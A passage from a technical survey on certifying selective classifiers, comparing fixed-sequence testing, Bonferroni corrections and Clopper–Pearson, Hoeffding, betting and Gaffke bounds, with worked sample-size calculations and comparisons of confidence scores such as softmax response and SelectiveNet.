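1. Let θ⁺ be the first threshold in the order whose true selective risk is above r*. We don't know which one it is, but neither the order nor the true risks depend on the calibration data, so it is the same threshold for every calibration set.
2. A false certification requires θ⁺ to pass, because every other risky threshold comes after it, and the procedure stops if θ⁺ fails.
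3. θ⁺ passes its own test with probability at most δ.

If no threshold is too risky, false certification is impossible. The proof does not require the tests to be independent or the risk to fall steadily. SGR lacks this protection because its search can reach its first risky threshold at many different points.

The thresholds must be fixed numbers, not ranks in the calibration set, because otherwise θ⁺ would change from sample to sample. Balaji takes them from the scores of the training examples. A separate batch of unlabelled inputs would also work, since setting the thresholds requires only scores.

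The same idea works with several sequences at once. *CascadeFilter* (2026) tunes a pair of thresholds so that a filter that takes little compute agrees with a reference model that takes much more. It arranges the pairs in tracks, divides the failure probability δ among the tracks and tests each track as a fixed sequence. Adding candidates to a track doesn't require dividing δ further, so the search can use a fine grid.

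### When the sequence stops too early

The procedure can end without certifying any threshold if it tests the strictest one first, which is the obvious order because selective risk usually rises as θ falls. The strictest thresholds accept so few examples that they cannot pass even without errors, and one failure ends the sequence. Balaji gives a case where the strictest threshold accepts nine examples and δ is 10%. Even if all nine are classified correctly, the upper limit on the selective risk is 23%, so the procedure stops at the first test for any target below that.

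The remedy is to start further down the sequence. Brom and Weigang skip every threshold that would fail even with no errors. Balaji chooses the starting point from the expected number of accepted examples, without looking at the calibration set, so the proof still holds. The starting point should not be the first threshold that could pass, because a single error there would fail the test and end the sequence. With r* = 1% and δ = 0.001, a threshold needs 688 accepted examples to pass with no errors. Starting at a threshold that accepts twice as many allows three errors.

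Balaji tested this on scores that predict whether a language model's solution to a school maths problem is right. The calibration sets were small (67 to 158 problems), and the target error rate was three quarters of each model's overall error rate. Averaged over 21 combinations of model and score, coverage was 5% with a Bonferroni correction over up to 20 thresholds and 7% when the list was cut to five. Testing only the starting threshold at the full δ gave 10%, and continuing down the sequence from there gave 16%. These averages include the many calibration sets for which a method certified no threshold, which count as zero coverage.

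The procedure can also stop early because of bumps in the risk-coverage curve. If a cluster of confident mistakes makes one threshold fail, the procedure never tests lower thresholds that would have passed. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting at several points in the order and dividing δ among them. With 20 starting points, each test uses δ/20, the same level as in a 20-point Bonferroni grid, but the sequences can cover many more thresholds.

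Brom and Weigang show that testing every threshold and keeping the lowest one that passes gives the same answer as fixed-sequence testing, unless some threshold passes below one that failed. The chance of exceeding r* is therefore at most δ plus the chance that the two methods disagree. A user can check whether they disagree on the calibration set at hand, but can only estimate how often they disagree in general.

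Choosing the threshold without a statistical test is much worse. Brom and Weigang ran 190 evaluations on models that choose among options supplied by the caller. Taking the lowest threshold whose measured accuracy met the target violated the guarantee in 147 of them, while fixed-sequence testing violated it in none.

### Choosing on one split and certifying on another

The most direct way to keep the calibration data from influencing the threshold is to choose the threshold on different data. The user splits the labelled examples at random, searches the first part by any method to pick one θ, and tests that θ once on the second part at the full δ. Because the second part had no influence on θ, the argument for a fixed threshold applies unchanged.

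*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares a Bonferroni correction with choosing a rule on a development split and testing it once on the calibration split. The system translates a language model's answers to maths problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It accepts an answer if the proof evidence meets three cut-offs, chosen from a grid of 125 combinations. With r* = 15%, δ = 5% and 151 calibration problems, the Bonferroni correction certified a rule in none of 20 random partitions of the data, while the single test certified a rule in 12 of them.

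The Bonferroni correction had almost no chance of succeeding here. At δ/125 it requires 49 accepted answers without an error, compared with 19 for a single test at the full δ, and Lean proved an answer for only 28% of the problems, or about 42 of the 151. When a better translator raised that share to 79%, the correction succeeded in 17 of 20 partitions.

With a single test, you can't try another threshold if the first one fails. A threshold that barely meets r* on the first split probably has a true risk close to r* or above it, so it will usually fail the test. It is better to pick one with some margin, although this reduces coverage.

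Split fixed-sequence testing, which Angelopoulos and colleagues also proposed, avoids staking everything on one threshold. It uses the first split to put many thresholds in order and the second to test them in that order. The open-source Python library MAPIE implements it in three steps:

1. Compute a p-value for every candidate threshold on the first split.
2. Go through a list of p-values from very small to 1. For each, pick the threshold whose own p-value is closest, and drop repeats. This gives an order from most to least promising.
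3. Test the thresholds in this order on the second split, each at the full δ, and stop at the first failure.

MAPIE's *Split Fixed Sequence Testing for Precision Control under Multiple Testing* demonstrates the method on artificial data with two classes. The goal is for at least 80% of positive predictions to be right (the precision), with 90% confidence. If we count only positive predictions as accepted, this corresponds to r* = 20% and δ = 10%. The demonstration has 100 candidate thresholds and 500 calibration examples, and the split method uses 150 of those examples to order the thresholds.

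| Method | Certified thresholds | Lowest certified θ | Precision on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 76.9% |
| Bonferroni | 50 | 0.495 | 85.6% |
| Holm | 53 | 0.465 | 85.5% |
| Split fixed sequence | 38 | 0.356 | 81.5% |

The split method reached the lowest threshold, and so the highest coverage, even though it had fewer examples for testing. It certified fewer thresholds than the other methods because it did not test every threshold, but this does not matter to a user who will deploy only one. This result comes from a single run on one data set, so it does not show how large the gain usually is.

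As the proof above shows, fixed-sequence testing gives a valid guarantee for any order fixed in advance, and a bad order only reduces coverage. The MAPIE documentation is therefore too strict when it states that ordinary fixed-sequence testing cannot be applied directly to precision because precision is not monotonic in the threshold.

### What the remedies cost

The remedies are easiest to compare when there are no accepted errors. A threshold then passes if (1 − r*)^n is at most the failure probability allowed for its test. The table uses r* = 1%, δ = 0.001 and m = 5,000. The last column gives the minimum share of the examples used for testing that a threshold must accept, with no errors, to pass.

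| Procedure | Level per test | Accepted examples needed | Share of test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold fixed in advance, or a fixed sequence | δ | 688 | 14% |
| SGR as published | δ/13 | 943 | 19% |
| Grid of 20 thresholds | δ/20 | 986 | 20% |
| Grid of 100 thresholds | δ/100 | 1,146 | 23% |
| Choosing on one half, testing once on the other | δ | 688 | 28% |
| Every calibration score as a candidate | δ/5,000 | 1,535 | 31% |

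The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate thresholds, so correcting for 5,000 thresholds takes a little over twice as many examples as testing one. A fixed grid of 20 thresholds needs only 43 more examples than SGR, and its bound has a complete proof.

Splitting the data in half requires less coverage than correcting for multiple candidate thresholds only if there are more than 1/δ candidates, which is 1,000 here but only 20 at δ = 5%. Using the larger part for the test helps. If 1,500 examples are enough to choose the threshold, testing on the other 3,500 lowers the coverage needed to 20%, the same as for the 20-point grid.

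## How many labelled examples does a guarantee need?

Only the calibration examples that the classifier accepts provide evidence about its selective risk. If it answers a fifth of its inputs, a calibration set of 1,000 contains about 200 such examples. The number of accepted examples needed for a guarantee depends on the target risk, the failure probability allowed for each test, the choice of bound, and how far the true risk lies below the target.

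### The minimum, with no errors

With no errors among n accepted examples, the Clopper–Pearson bound certifies a threshold if (1 − r*)^n is at most δ′, the failure probability left for one test after any correction for searching. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(1/δ′) / ln(1/(1 − r*)).

For small targets the denominator is close to r*, so the requirement is roughly ln(1/δ′)/r* examples. Halving the target doubles the requirement. Making δ′ ten times smaller adds only about 2.3/r* examples, or 46 at a 5% target.

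With Hoeffding's bound, the margin √(ln(1/δ′)/2n) must be at most r*, which gives

n ≥ ln(1/δ′) / (2r*²).

With Hoeffding's bound, halving the target error rate r* quadruples the number of labelled examples needed. This bound needs about 1/(2r*) times as many examples as Clopper–Pearson, which is 5 times as many at a 10% target and 50 times as many at 1%.

Zhou and Wang calculate this for 200 calibration examples and δ = 10%. They treat every calibration score as a candidate threshold, so δ′ = 0.1/200 = 0.0005. The table adds a 20% target and the empirical Bernstein bound, explained below.

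| Target r* | Clopper–Pearson | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35 | 131 | 96 |
| 10% | 73 | 261 | 381 |
| 5% | 149 | 522 | 1,521 |

Zhou and Wang give 380 and 1,520 examples for Hoeffding's bound because they round down. With 200 examples, Hoeffding's bound cannot guarantee an error rate of at most 10%, even for a classifier that makes no errors. The Clopper–Pearson bound can if the 73 most confident answers are all correct.

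The same formula explains a result in *ShiftGuard*, where correcting for 315 rules reduces δ′ to about 0.016%. A 5% error target then requires 171 accepted examples without an error, compared with 59 for a single threshold tested at the full δ of 5%. With 250 calibration images, the best scores accepted 178 without an error, and the bound was 4.80%. If the classifier had made one mistake among those 178, the threshold would have failed.

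More labels let lower thresholds pass, with diminishing returns. When *ShiftGuard* ranked images by the entropy of the class probabilities (a measure of how evenly they are spread), test coverage at the 5% error target was 71% with 250 calibration images, 81% with 500 and 85% with 1,000.

The required calibration set size is the number of accepted examples needed divided by the expected coverage. At 40% coverage, getting 171 accepted examples takes about 430 labelled ones. Computing κ requires no labels, so a user with a fixed grid of thresholds can reduce the labelling by scoring a large batch of inputs first and labelling only those above the lowest threshold, since the others would not count in any test.

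### Allowing for some errors

The zero-error figure is a bare minimum, and planning around it is risky. Take a single threshold fixed in advance, with r* and δ′ both 5%. A classifier with a true selective risk of 1% has only a 55% chance of getting all 59 examples right. Accepting more examples leaves room for mistakes:

| Errors among accepted | Accepted examples needed | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|
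| 0 | 59 | 0% |
| 1 | 93 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 124 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 208 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 336 | 3.0% |

With 124 accepted examples, the same classifier passes 87% of the time. The number of examples needed grows quickly as the true risk approaches the target. For an 80% chance of passing, a classifier with a true risk of 2.5% needs about 360 accepted examples, and one with a true risk of 4% needs about 2,700. In this range, the number is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap. This is another reason to choose a threshold that keeps the true risk some margin below the target, especially when labels are scarce.

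### Which bound to use

When every answer is either right or wrong, Clopper–Pearson is the natural choice, because the other bounds must also hold for losses anywhere between 0 and 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes Clopper–Pearson as exact but often conservative.

Some tasks have graded losses. If a system extracts ten fields from an invoice and gets three wrong, the loss for that invoice might be 0.3. Selective risk is then the average loss among accepted inputs, and the binomial formula no longer applies. Hoeffding's bound does apply, and it is useful for rough planning because it can be worked out by hand, but its margin is the same however much the losses vary.

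The empirical Bernstein bound uses the variance V of the observed losses. In the version that Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, uses, the limit for one threshold is

measured risk + √( 2V · ln(3/δ′) / n ) + 3 · ln(3/δ′) / n.

The middle term is small when the losses vary little, as they do when errors are rare. The last term doesn't depend on the variance and dominates in small samples. The table compares the bounds for right-or-wrong answers at δ′ = 0.5%, with a measured error rate of 1.6% in both rows.

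| Errors / accepted | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 500 | 8.9% | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| 80 / 5,000 | 3.9% | 2.6% | 2.1% |

The empirical Bernstein bound is therefore most useful for graded losses when there are thousands of accepted examples and the user wants a closed formula. With fewer accepted examples, betting-based bounds work better for these losses.

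### The betting bound, step by step

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, derive confidence limits from an imaginary game. To test whether the true risk could be as high as some value b, a player bets that the losses will turn out lower than b on average. If the player gets rich enough, b is too high to be believed. For an upper limit on selective risk, the game goes as follows:

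1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Before looking at the next accepted example, choose a stake ν between 0 and 1. It may depend on the losses seen so far but not on the next one.
3. Look at the example's loss ℓ and multiply the wealth by 1 + ν(b − ℓ).
4. If the wealth ever reaches 1/δ′, rule out b.
5. Play the game for other values of b on the same examples. The upper limit is the smallest b ruled out.

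With b = 10% and a constant stake of 0.5, a right answer (ℓ = 0) multiplies the wealth by 1.05, a half-wrong one (ℓ = 0.5) by 0.80 and a wrong one (ℓ = 1) by 0.55. About twelve right answers make up for one wrong one. At δ′ = 5%, the wealth must reach 20, which takes 62 right answers in a row.

If the true risk is b or higher, each bet loses money or breaks even on average, whatever the stake. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that the player's wealth ever reaches 1/δ′ times its starting value is then at most δ′. The upper limit is too low only if this happens in the game where b equals the true risk, so the limit fails with probability at most δ′.

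Validity doesn't depend on the stakes, but the tightness of the limit does. In the example, a stake of 1 would rule out 10% after 32 right answers instead of 62. The largest stake that cannot push the wealth below zero is 1/(1 − b), or 1.11 here. It would need only 29, exactly the Clopper–Pearson minimum, but a single wrong answer would wipe out the player's wealth for good. Practical rules set the stake from the data. Zhou and Wang use

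ν = min( 1, √( 2 ln(1/δ′) / (n · σ̂²) ) ),

where σ̂² is a running estimate of the variance from earlier losses. The less the losses have varied, the larger the stake. They also shuffle the accepted examples before playing. If the examples came in order of confidence, the early losses would tend to be lower than the later ones, and the bets would no longer be fair.

According to *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023), the Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds are special cases of the betting framework. Hoeffding's bound corresponds to a game that is worse than fair for most loss distributions, so its limit is loose.

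With betting, Ville's inequality holds at every step of the game, so a user who fixes the threshold in advance can buy labels one at a time and stop as soon as the limit drops below r*. Clopper–Pearson requires a sample size set beforehand, because checking it after every new label and stopping at the first pass would give a threshold with too high an error rate many chances to pass by luck.

The usual betting rules are wasteful when the sample size is fixed. Voráček and Orabona (*STaR-Bets*, 2025) point out that a player with one bet left should stake everything, since ending just short of 1/δ′ is no better than ending with nothing, and that a player who has reached 1/δ′ should stop. Their method recalculates each stake from the number of bets left and the factor by which the wealth still has to grow. They prove that the same change to Hoeffding's bound makes it at least as tight as the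 original on every sample, and tighter on some.

### An audit on randomly split data

Zhou and Wang compared the Hoeffding, Clopper–Pearson and betting bounds with uncorrected tuning on the measured error rate. They first used synthetic data in which 10%, 30% or 50% of answers were wrong. The scores of right and wrong answers followed normal distributions with means 1.5 standard deviations apart. They set δ to 10% and ran 100 trials per setting, each with 200 calibration examples and 5,000 test examples. The table gives average coverage for some of the settings, and its last column gives the share of trials in which the test error rate under uncorrected tuning exceeded the target.

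| Answers wrong | r* | Hoeffding | Betting | Clopper–Pearson | Uncorrected | Uncorrected, over target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 84.7% | 49% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 49.4% | 54.5% | 98.2% | 9% |
| 30% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40.1% | 73% |
| 30% | 20% | 0% | 43.6% | 48.1% | 83.1% | 59% |
| 50% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.8% | 70% |
| 50% | 20% | 0% | 2.6% | 4.3% | 45.4% | 54% |

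The certified rules never exceeded a target error rate, but at the 5% target they answered almost nothing, because a run of 149 right answers was rare in this data. Hoeffding's bound certified some coverage in only one of the nine settings. In that setting, 10% of answers were wrong and the target was 20%, so a user could have met the target by accepting every answer.

The audit then turned to two real tasks. In one, a detector listened to recordings of machines and had to notice faults, with half of the 1,400 clips coming from faulty machines. In the other, a detector had to tell 800 real photographs from 700 AI-generated images. An error meant a missed fault or a fake accepted as real. Zhou and Wang split each data set in half at random 50 times, so that calibration and test data came from the same population. (They also tested groups absent from calibration, which is a separate problem.)

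Uncorrected tuning exceeded the target error rate in 20% to 68% of the splits for machine sounds and in 34% to 52% for images. The certified rules did so in 0% to 2%, well within the permitted 10%. The figures for uncorrected tuning are partly due to noise in the test. In the setting with the 68% rate, the tuned thresholds accepted an average of 3.3% of the test clips, or about 23. With so few clips, the measured error rate can easily exceed a 20% target even when the true error rate does not. The synthetic trials are better evidence because their test sets are larger.

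The machine-sound scores were weak, with an AUC between 0.60 and 0.65. AUC is the probability that a score ranks a random faulty clip as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. At targets of up to 20%, every certified rule declined nearly all the clips. The image detector, with an AUC of 0.835, did somewhat better. Clopper–Pearson certified 10% coverage at a 20% target and 72% at a 40% target. More labels would help the image detector, but they help little when a score fails to separate right answers from wrong ones, because then no threshold has a low enough true risk.

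### Accepted and wrong, or wrong among the accepted?

Basu compared nine combinations of a bound and a correction for multiple thresholds, using a digital assistant that receives many similar requests. A small classifier sorts each request into a category. If the classifier's confidence is high enough, the assistant reuses a stored response; otherwise, it passes the request to a large language model. The table gives coverage on MASSIVE, a collection of such requests in eight categories, with 549 calibration examples, 100 candidate thresholds and δ = 10%. A dash means that no threshold passed.

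| Method | Limit 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, Bonferroni | – | – | – | 73.8% |
| Empirical Bernstein, Bonferroni | – | – | 6.0% | 79.6% |
| Hoeffding, fixed sequence | – | – | 51.5% | 94.0% |
| Empirical Bernstein, fixed sequence | – | 6.0% | 67.3% | 94.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson, fixed sequence | 48.5% | 59.1% | 83.9% | 100% |
| Betting, fixed sequence | 6.0% | 62.7% | 83.9% | 96.0% |
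| PAC-Bayes (can use a prior guess at the risk) | 6.0% | 51.5% | 70.5% | 94.0% |
| Wasserstein (allows the risk to drift by one point) | – | – | – | 62.7% |
| CVaR (limits the average loss in the worst 20% of cases) | – | – | – | – |

With Hoeffding's bound, replacing the Bonferroni correction with fixed-sequence testing raised coverage from 74% to 94% at the 10% limit. Switching from Hoeffding to Clopper–Pearson made the largest difference at strict limits, where coverage rose from zero to nearly half.

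These coverages are not comparable with Zhou and Wang's, because Basu's limit applies to a different quantity, the probability that a request is both accepted and answered wrongly. This joint error rate equals selective risk multiplied by coverage, so it is never higher than the selective risk and is much lower when coverage is low. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests, answers 200 from storage and gets 90 of those wrong. Its joint error rate is 9%, which satisfies a 10% limit, but its selective risk is 45%.

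On Basu's second data set, NyayaBench v2, the reported joint error rate on the test data is 2.1% at 18.5% coverage. With 146 test requests, those percentages correspond to 27 accepted requests, 3 of them answered wrongly, so the error rate among accepted requests was 11%.

The joint limit also requires fewer labels, because every declined example counts as a trial without an error. Suppose 25 of 134 calibration examples are accepted and all 25 answers are right. At δ′ = 10%, the Clopper–Pearson limit on the joint error rate is 1.7%, while the limit on selective risk is 8.8%.

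A joint limit suits someone who wants to cap the number of wrong actions per thousand requests. A user who sees only the accepted answers and wants to know how far to trust them needs a limit on selective risk. For a joint limit to keep selective risk at or below r*, it must be at most r* times the coverage. At 18.5% coverage, a 10% target for selective risk requires a joint limit of 1.85%.

### Does betting beat Clopper–Pearson?

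Basu states that the betting bound is provably tighter than Clopper–Pearson, citing Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, but their abstract claims an improvement over bounds of the Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein type. Basu's own results are mixed. On MASSIVE, Clopper–Pearson gives far more coverage at the 1% limit and slightly more at 10%, while the betting bound gives more at 2%. On NyayaBench v2, the betting bound gives more coverage at the 15% and 20% limits. Each comparison uses a single split of the data, so small differences are weak evidence that either bound is better.

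For right-or-wrong answers, Zhou and Wang found the opposite. They repeatedly drew samples of 200 answers with a true error rate of 10% and computed upper limits on the error rate at a 5% failure probability. The limits averaged 14.3% for Clopper–Pearson, 15.6% for betting and 18.7% for Hoeffding. In their synthetic audit, Clopper–Pearson's coverage matched or exceeded that of betting in eight of nine settings and was half a percentage point lower in the ninth.

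Theory also favours Clopper–Pearson here. In *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*, Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) study a bound that Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005, which gives the same limit as Clopper–Pearson for right-or-wrong losses. They show that Gaffke's bound is never looser than betting with a constant stake, even the best one in hindsight, when the player's final wealth decides the test. In large samples, that best stake puts the limit about √(2 ln(1/δ′)) standard errors above the measured rate. At δ′ = 10% this is 2.15, compared with 1.28 for Clopper–Pearson. At Zhou and Wang's δ′ of 0.0005 the figures are closer, at 3.90 and 3.29, which helps explain why betting came so close in their audit.

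Betting with changing stakes can still give a tighter bound than Clopper–Pearson on particular samples. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) proves that Gaffke's bound is at least as tight as every other valid bound that ranks samples in the same order. Clopper–Pearson ranks samples by their number of errors, so to beat it, a bound must treat two samples with equally many errors differently, for example according to when the errors came. With independent examples, the order of the errors carries no information about the risk. Betting's tighter bounds in Basu's tables must come from the order of the examples or from implementation details, and neither is a reason to prefer betting for right-or-wrong answers.

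Gaffke's bound is also a strong option for graded losses. The calculation adds one extra loss of 1 to the n accepted losses, then takes a weighted average using n + 1 random weights that sum to one, with every such combination equally likely. The upper limit is the value that this average stays below with probability 1 − δ′ over the draw of the weights. The bound's validity was a conjecture for two decades until Vlassis and Thomas proved it for independent examples in 2026.

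In *Exact, narrow and fast*, Abraham (2026) compared 95% intervals on samples of up to 30 losses, each equal to 0, ½ or 1. With 30 losses, the average width was 0.27 for Gaffke's interval, 0.32 for betting, 0.47 for Hoeffding and 0.85 for empirical Bernstein. The textbook interval based on the normal distribution was narrower, at 0.24, but for some loss distributions it contained the true mean only 31% of the time. Abraham's Python and R packages compute Gaffke's interval in under a millisecond. They split the failure probability between the interval's two ends, so a user who needs only the upper limit at level δ′ enters 2δ′.

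## If any confidence function will do, what does a better one buy?

A better confidence function increases coverage. The guarantee holds for any κ fixed before calibration, even a random number or a score that someone tampered with beforehand, as long as the deployed system uses the same tampered score.

Suppose a classifier gets 20% of all inputs wrong, and the target error rate r* is 5%. We can compare three confidence scores. The perfect score ranks every right answer above every wrong one, the random score ignores the input, and the reversed score ranks every wrong answer above every right one.

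| Score | Risk at 20% coverage | At 50% | At 80% | At 100% | Greatest coverage with risk ≤ 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 84% |
| Random | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | none |
| Reversed | 100% | 40% | 25% | 20% | none |

With the perfect score, the classifier can give all its right answers (80% of inputs) and then add wrong ones until they make up 5% of the answers given. Its coverage is then 80%/95% = 84%. If 1,000 calibration examples contain 200 errors and δ is 5%, fixed-sequence testing on a fine grid certifies about 83% coverage.

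With the random score, every threshold has a risk of 20%, so none should pass. A threshold that accepts only 59 calibration examples could pass if all 59 answers were right, but that would happen in about two calibration sets in a million, far less often than the permitted 5%. The reversed score does no better, because its risk falls to 20% only when the classifier answers everything. The guarantee holds for all three scores, but two of them produce a classifier that never answers.

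A good κ helps only when the classifier's overall error rate is above the target. If the target were 25%, the classifier could classify every input, and the choice of κ would hardly matter.

### Only the order counts

Applying any strictly increasing function, such as dividing by ten, to both κ and θ leaves the accepted inputs and the bound unchanged. The function must be strictly increasing so that it doesn't create ties. Histogram binning, a calibration method that replaces all the scores in an interval with one value, does create ties, and the classifier must then accept or decline each tied group as a whole. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* advises against histogram binning for this reason.

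Temperature scaling can change the order when there are three or more classes. The table shows how this happens for two inputs when the logits (the network's raw class scores) are divided by a temperature T:

| Input | Logits | Largest softmax score, T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 4, −6 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| B | 3, 0, 0 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

Input A has one strong rival to the top class, and input B has two weak ones. Raising the temperature gives weak rivals more weight, so B's confidence drops below A's. With two classes there is only one rival, so the order can't change. Cattelan and Silva (2023) point out in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* that ranking inputs by their largest logit, or by the gap between their two largest, gives the same order at any temperature.

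In practice, temperature scaling has only a small effect on ranking. In the CIFAR-100 tests of *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks improved the risk-coverage curves far more than temperature scaling did.

### The best possible order

If the distribution were known, each input x would have a known probability of error, P(f(X) ≠ Y | X = x), and the best κ would rank inputs by it, lowest first. This ranking is best because if a rule accepted some inputs with a 12% chance of error and declined equally common ones with a 4% chance, swapping the two groups would lower the risk without changing the coverage.

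Chow's rule uses this order, which Franc and colleagues proved is optimal for any fixed classifier, however poor. Any score that ranks the inputs in this order works as well as the probabilities.

The cut-off on an input's probability of error can be higher than the target risk r*. Suppose half of all inputs have a 1% chance of error, 30% have a 6% chance and 20% have a 30% chance. Answering only the first two groups gives a selective risk of 2.9%. If r* is 5%, the optimal rule also answers 34% of the third group, chosen at random, which raises coverage to 86.8% and the risk to exactly 5%. The rule can accept answers with a 30% chance of being wrong because the lower error rates in the first two groups keep the average at 5%.

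Nobody knows the true class probabilities for real data. In theory, the usual choice of κ, the network's largest softmax score, would give an optimal ranking if the softmax scores equaled those probabilities, because the largest score would then be the probability that the answer is right.

### The least a classifier must decline

Even a perfect score can't avoid declining some inputs if the classifier's overall error is above the target. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out how many. Let μ be the average loss over all inputs, M the largest possible loss and c the coverage. The average over all inputs combines the accepted and the declined:

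μ = c · (average loss of accepted) + (1 − c) · (average loss of declined)

A valid rule keeps the first average at or below r*, and the second can't exceed M. So μ ≤ c · r* + (1 − c) · M, and solving for the share declined gives

1 − c ≥ (μ − r*) / (M − r*).

For answers that are simply right or wrong, M is 1. With μ = 20% and r* = 5%, the minimum is 0.15/0.95 = 15.8%, which matches the 84% coverage of the perfect score above.

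Kotte's example is a language model with 72 billion parameters that picks out names in text, with an average loss μ of 0.24. For r* = 0.10, it must decline at least 0.14/0.90 = 15.6% of inputs. For the same target, a model with 3 billion parameters and an average loss of 0.42 must decline at least 35.6%. More calibration data or a better bound would not change these figures. A user needs only an estimate of μ to calculate them, and so can check whether a target is realistic before building anything.

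A model often has to decline far more than the minimum. The loss in Kotte's example is graded, since a model may find some of the names in a sentence and miss others. In the extreme case where every answer had a loss of 0.24, no selection could bring the average down to 0.10, and the model would have to decline everything. Kotte splits the share declined into the minimum, an excess due to how the losses are spread, and an excess due to the score's ordering. A better score can shrink only the last part, and only as far as the inputs allow. In the three-group example, the overall error is 8.3%, so the formula gives a minimum of 3.5%, but the optimal rule declines 13.2% because nothing in the hard inputs distinguishes the three in ten that the classifier will get wrong.

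Classifiers that use real scores also decline more inputs than necessary. The CIFAR-10 network in the 2017 experiments had an overall error rate of 6.5%, so it had to decline at least 5.6% of images to meet a 1% target. With the largest softmax score as κ, it declined 21%.

### The scores in use

Write p₁ and p₂ for the largest and second-largest softmax scores, and z₁ and z₂ for the corresponding logits.

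| Score | κ(x) | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | p₁ | none |
| Softmax margin | p₁ − p₂ | none |
| Negative entropy | Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ | none |
| Max logit | z₁ | none |
| Logit margin | z₁ − z₂ | none |
| Dropout variance | minus the variance of the top class's score over repeated runs, each with random neurons switched off | often 100 runs per input |
| Ensemble | the largest softmax score after averaging several networks | training and running them all |
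| Trained selector | the output of a component trained to accept or decline | retraining |

Confidence scores computed from the same network can rank images differently. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, gives the example of two images with class probabilities (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.55, 0.23, 0.22). Softmax response ranks the first image higher, 0.60 to 0.55, but the softmax margin, which is the difference between the top two probabilities, ranks the second higher, 0.32 to 0.21.

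Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, object to softmax-based scores because they depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves every answer the same but can reorder the softmax scores, as changing the temperature does. Liang and colleagues propose using margins between raw logits instead, which they found more reliable on data that mix familiar and altered inputs.

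The most ambitious option is to train the selector together with the classifier. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, compare it to an exam in which students must answer any five of ten questions, where a student who studies only the easiest five topics should do better than one who studies all ten. Their network has a shared body and three outputs: one predicts the label, one gives a selection score between 0 and 1, and an auxiliary one also predicts the label but plays a part only in training. The user picks a target coverage c₀ and the network minimises

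½ · [loss on accepted examples + 32 · max(0, c₀ − coverage)²] + ½ · [auxiliary loss on all examples].

The squared term penalises the network for accepting too few examples. The auxiliary loss trains the network on every example. Without this loss, the network would settle on an easy subset before it had learned useful features.

On CIFAR-10 at 80% coverage, SelectiveNet's error rate was 0.86%, compared with 1.05% for softmax response and 1.08% for dropout variance on an ordinary network. At 70% coverage the figures were 0.32%, 0.42% and 0.43%. SelectiveNet requires a separately trained network for each target coverage. SGR can be applied to the trained network as to any other f and κ.

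### How to compare scores

The usual summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC):

AURC = ∫ R(c) dc, from c = 0 to c = 1,

where R(c) is the selective risk at coverage c. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the expected selective risk if the coverage were picked uniformly at random. For the three scores at the start of this section, the areas are 0.021 for the perfect score, 0.200 for the random one and 0.522 for the reversed one. The perfect score's area is not zero because at high coverage it has to accept the errors too. It equals μ + (1 − μ) ln(1 − μ), which depends only on the classifier's error rate, and subtracting it gives the excess AURC, a fairer measure for comparing scores across classifiers of different accuracy.

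AURC gives great weight to the most confident answers. In a sample of 1,000, an error on the most confident answer raises AURC about eleven times as much as an error just below the middle of the ranking. Kuboyama uses a variant, AUGRC, that replaces selective risk with the joint probability that an answer is accepted and wrong. Under AUGRC, the top error counts only twice as much as the middle one.

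A user with a fixed target risk r* needs to compare scores by their coverage at r*, which neither area measures. As Cattelan and Silva note, if two curves cross, the score with the smaller area may be the worse one at r*.

Their own study shows how large the difference can be. They collected 84 trained ImageNet classifiers and changed only the confidence function. EfficientNet-V2-XL was among the worst at ranking its answers by confidence. With softmax response, its error rate stayed above 5% at every coverage, so no procedure could have certified a 2% target. They then subtracted the mean from each input's logits, divided the results by a measure of their overall size, and used the largest value as the confidence score. With this score, the same network reached a 2% error rate at 55.3% coverage. After similar tuning, a classifier's selective performance depended almost entirely on its accuracy.

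### What the comparisons found

In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two confidence scores, softmax response and dropout variance. The two gave nearly identical risk-coverage curves on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, counting only the network's first choice, the error rate at 60% coverage was 10% with softmax response and more than 20% with dropout variance. They used softmax response, which also takes less compute, for the rest of the paper.

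The advantage of trained selectors has held up less well. Comparing a network that has a trained selector with an ordinary network changes both f and κ, so a lower error rate may come from a better classifier. Leo Feng and colleagues separated the two effects in 2023. According to Cattelan and Silva, Feng's team found that networks trained with some of the best selector-training methods did even better when the user discarded the trained selector and ranked inputs by softmax response. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) cites the same result and proposes a new training method that keeps the selector.

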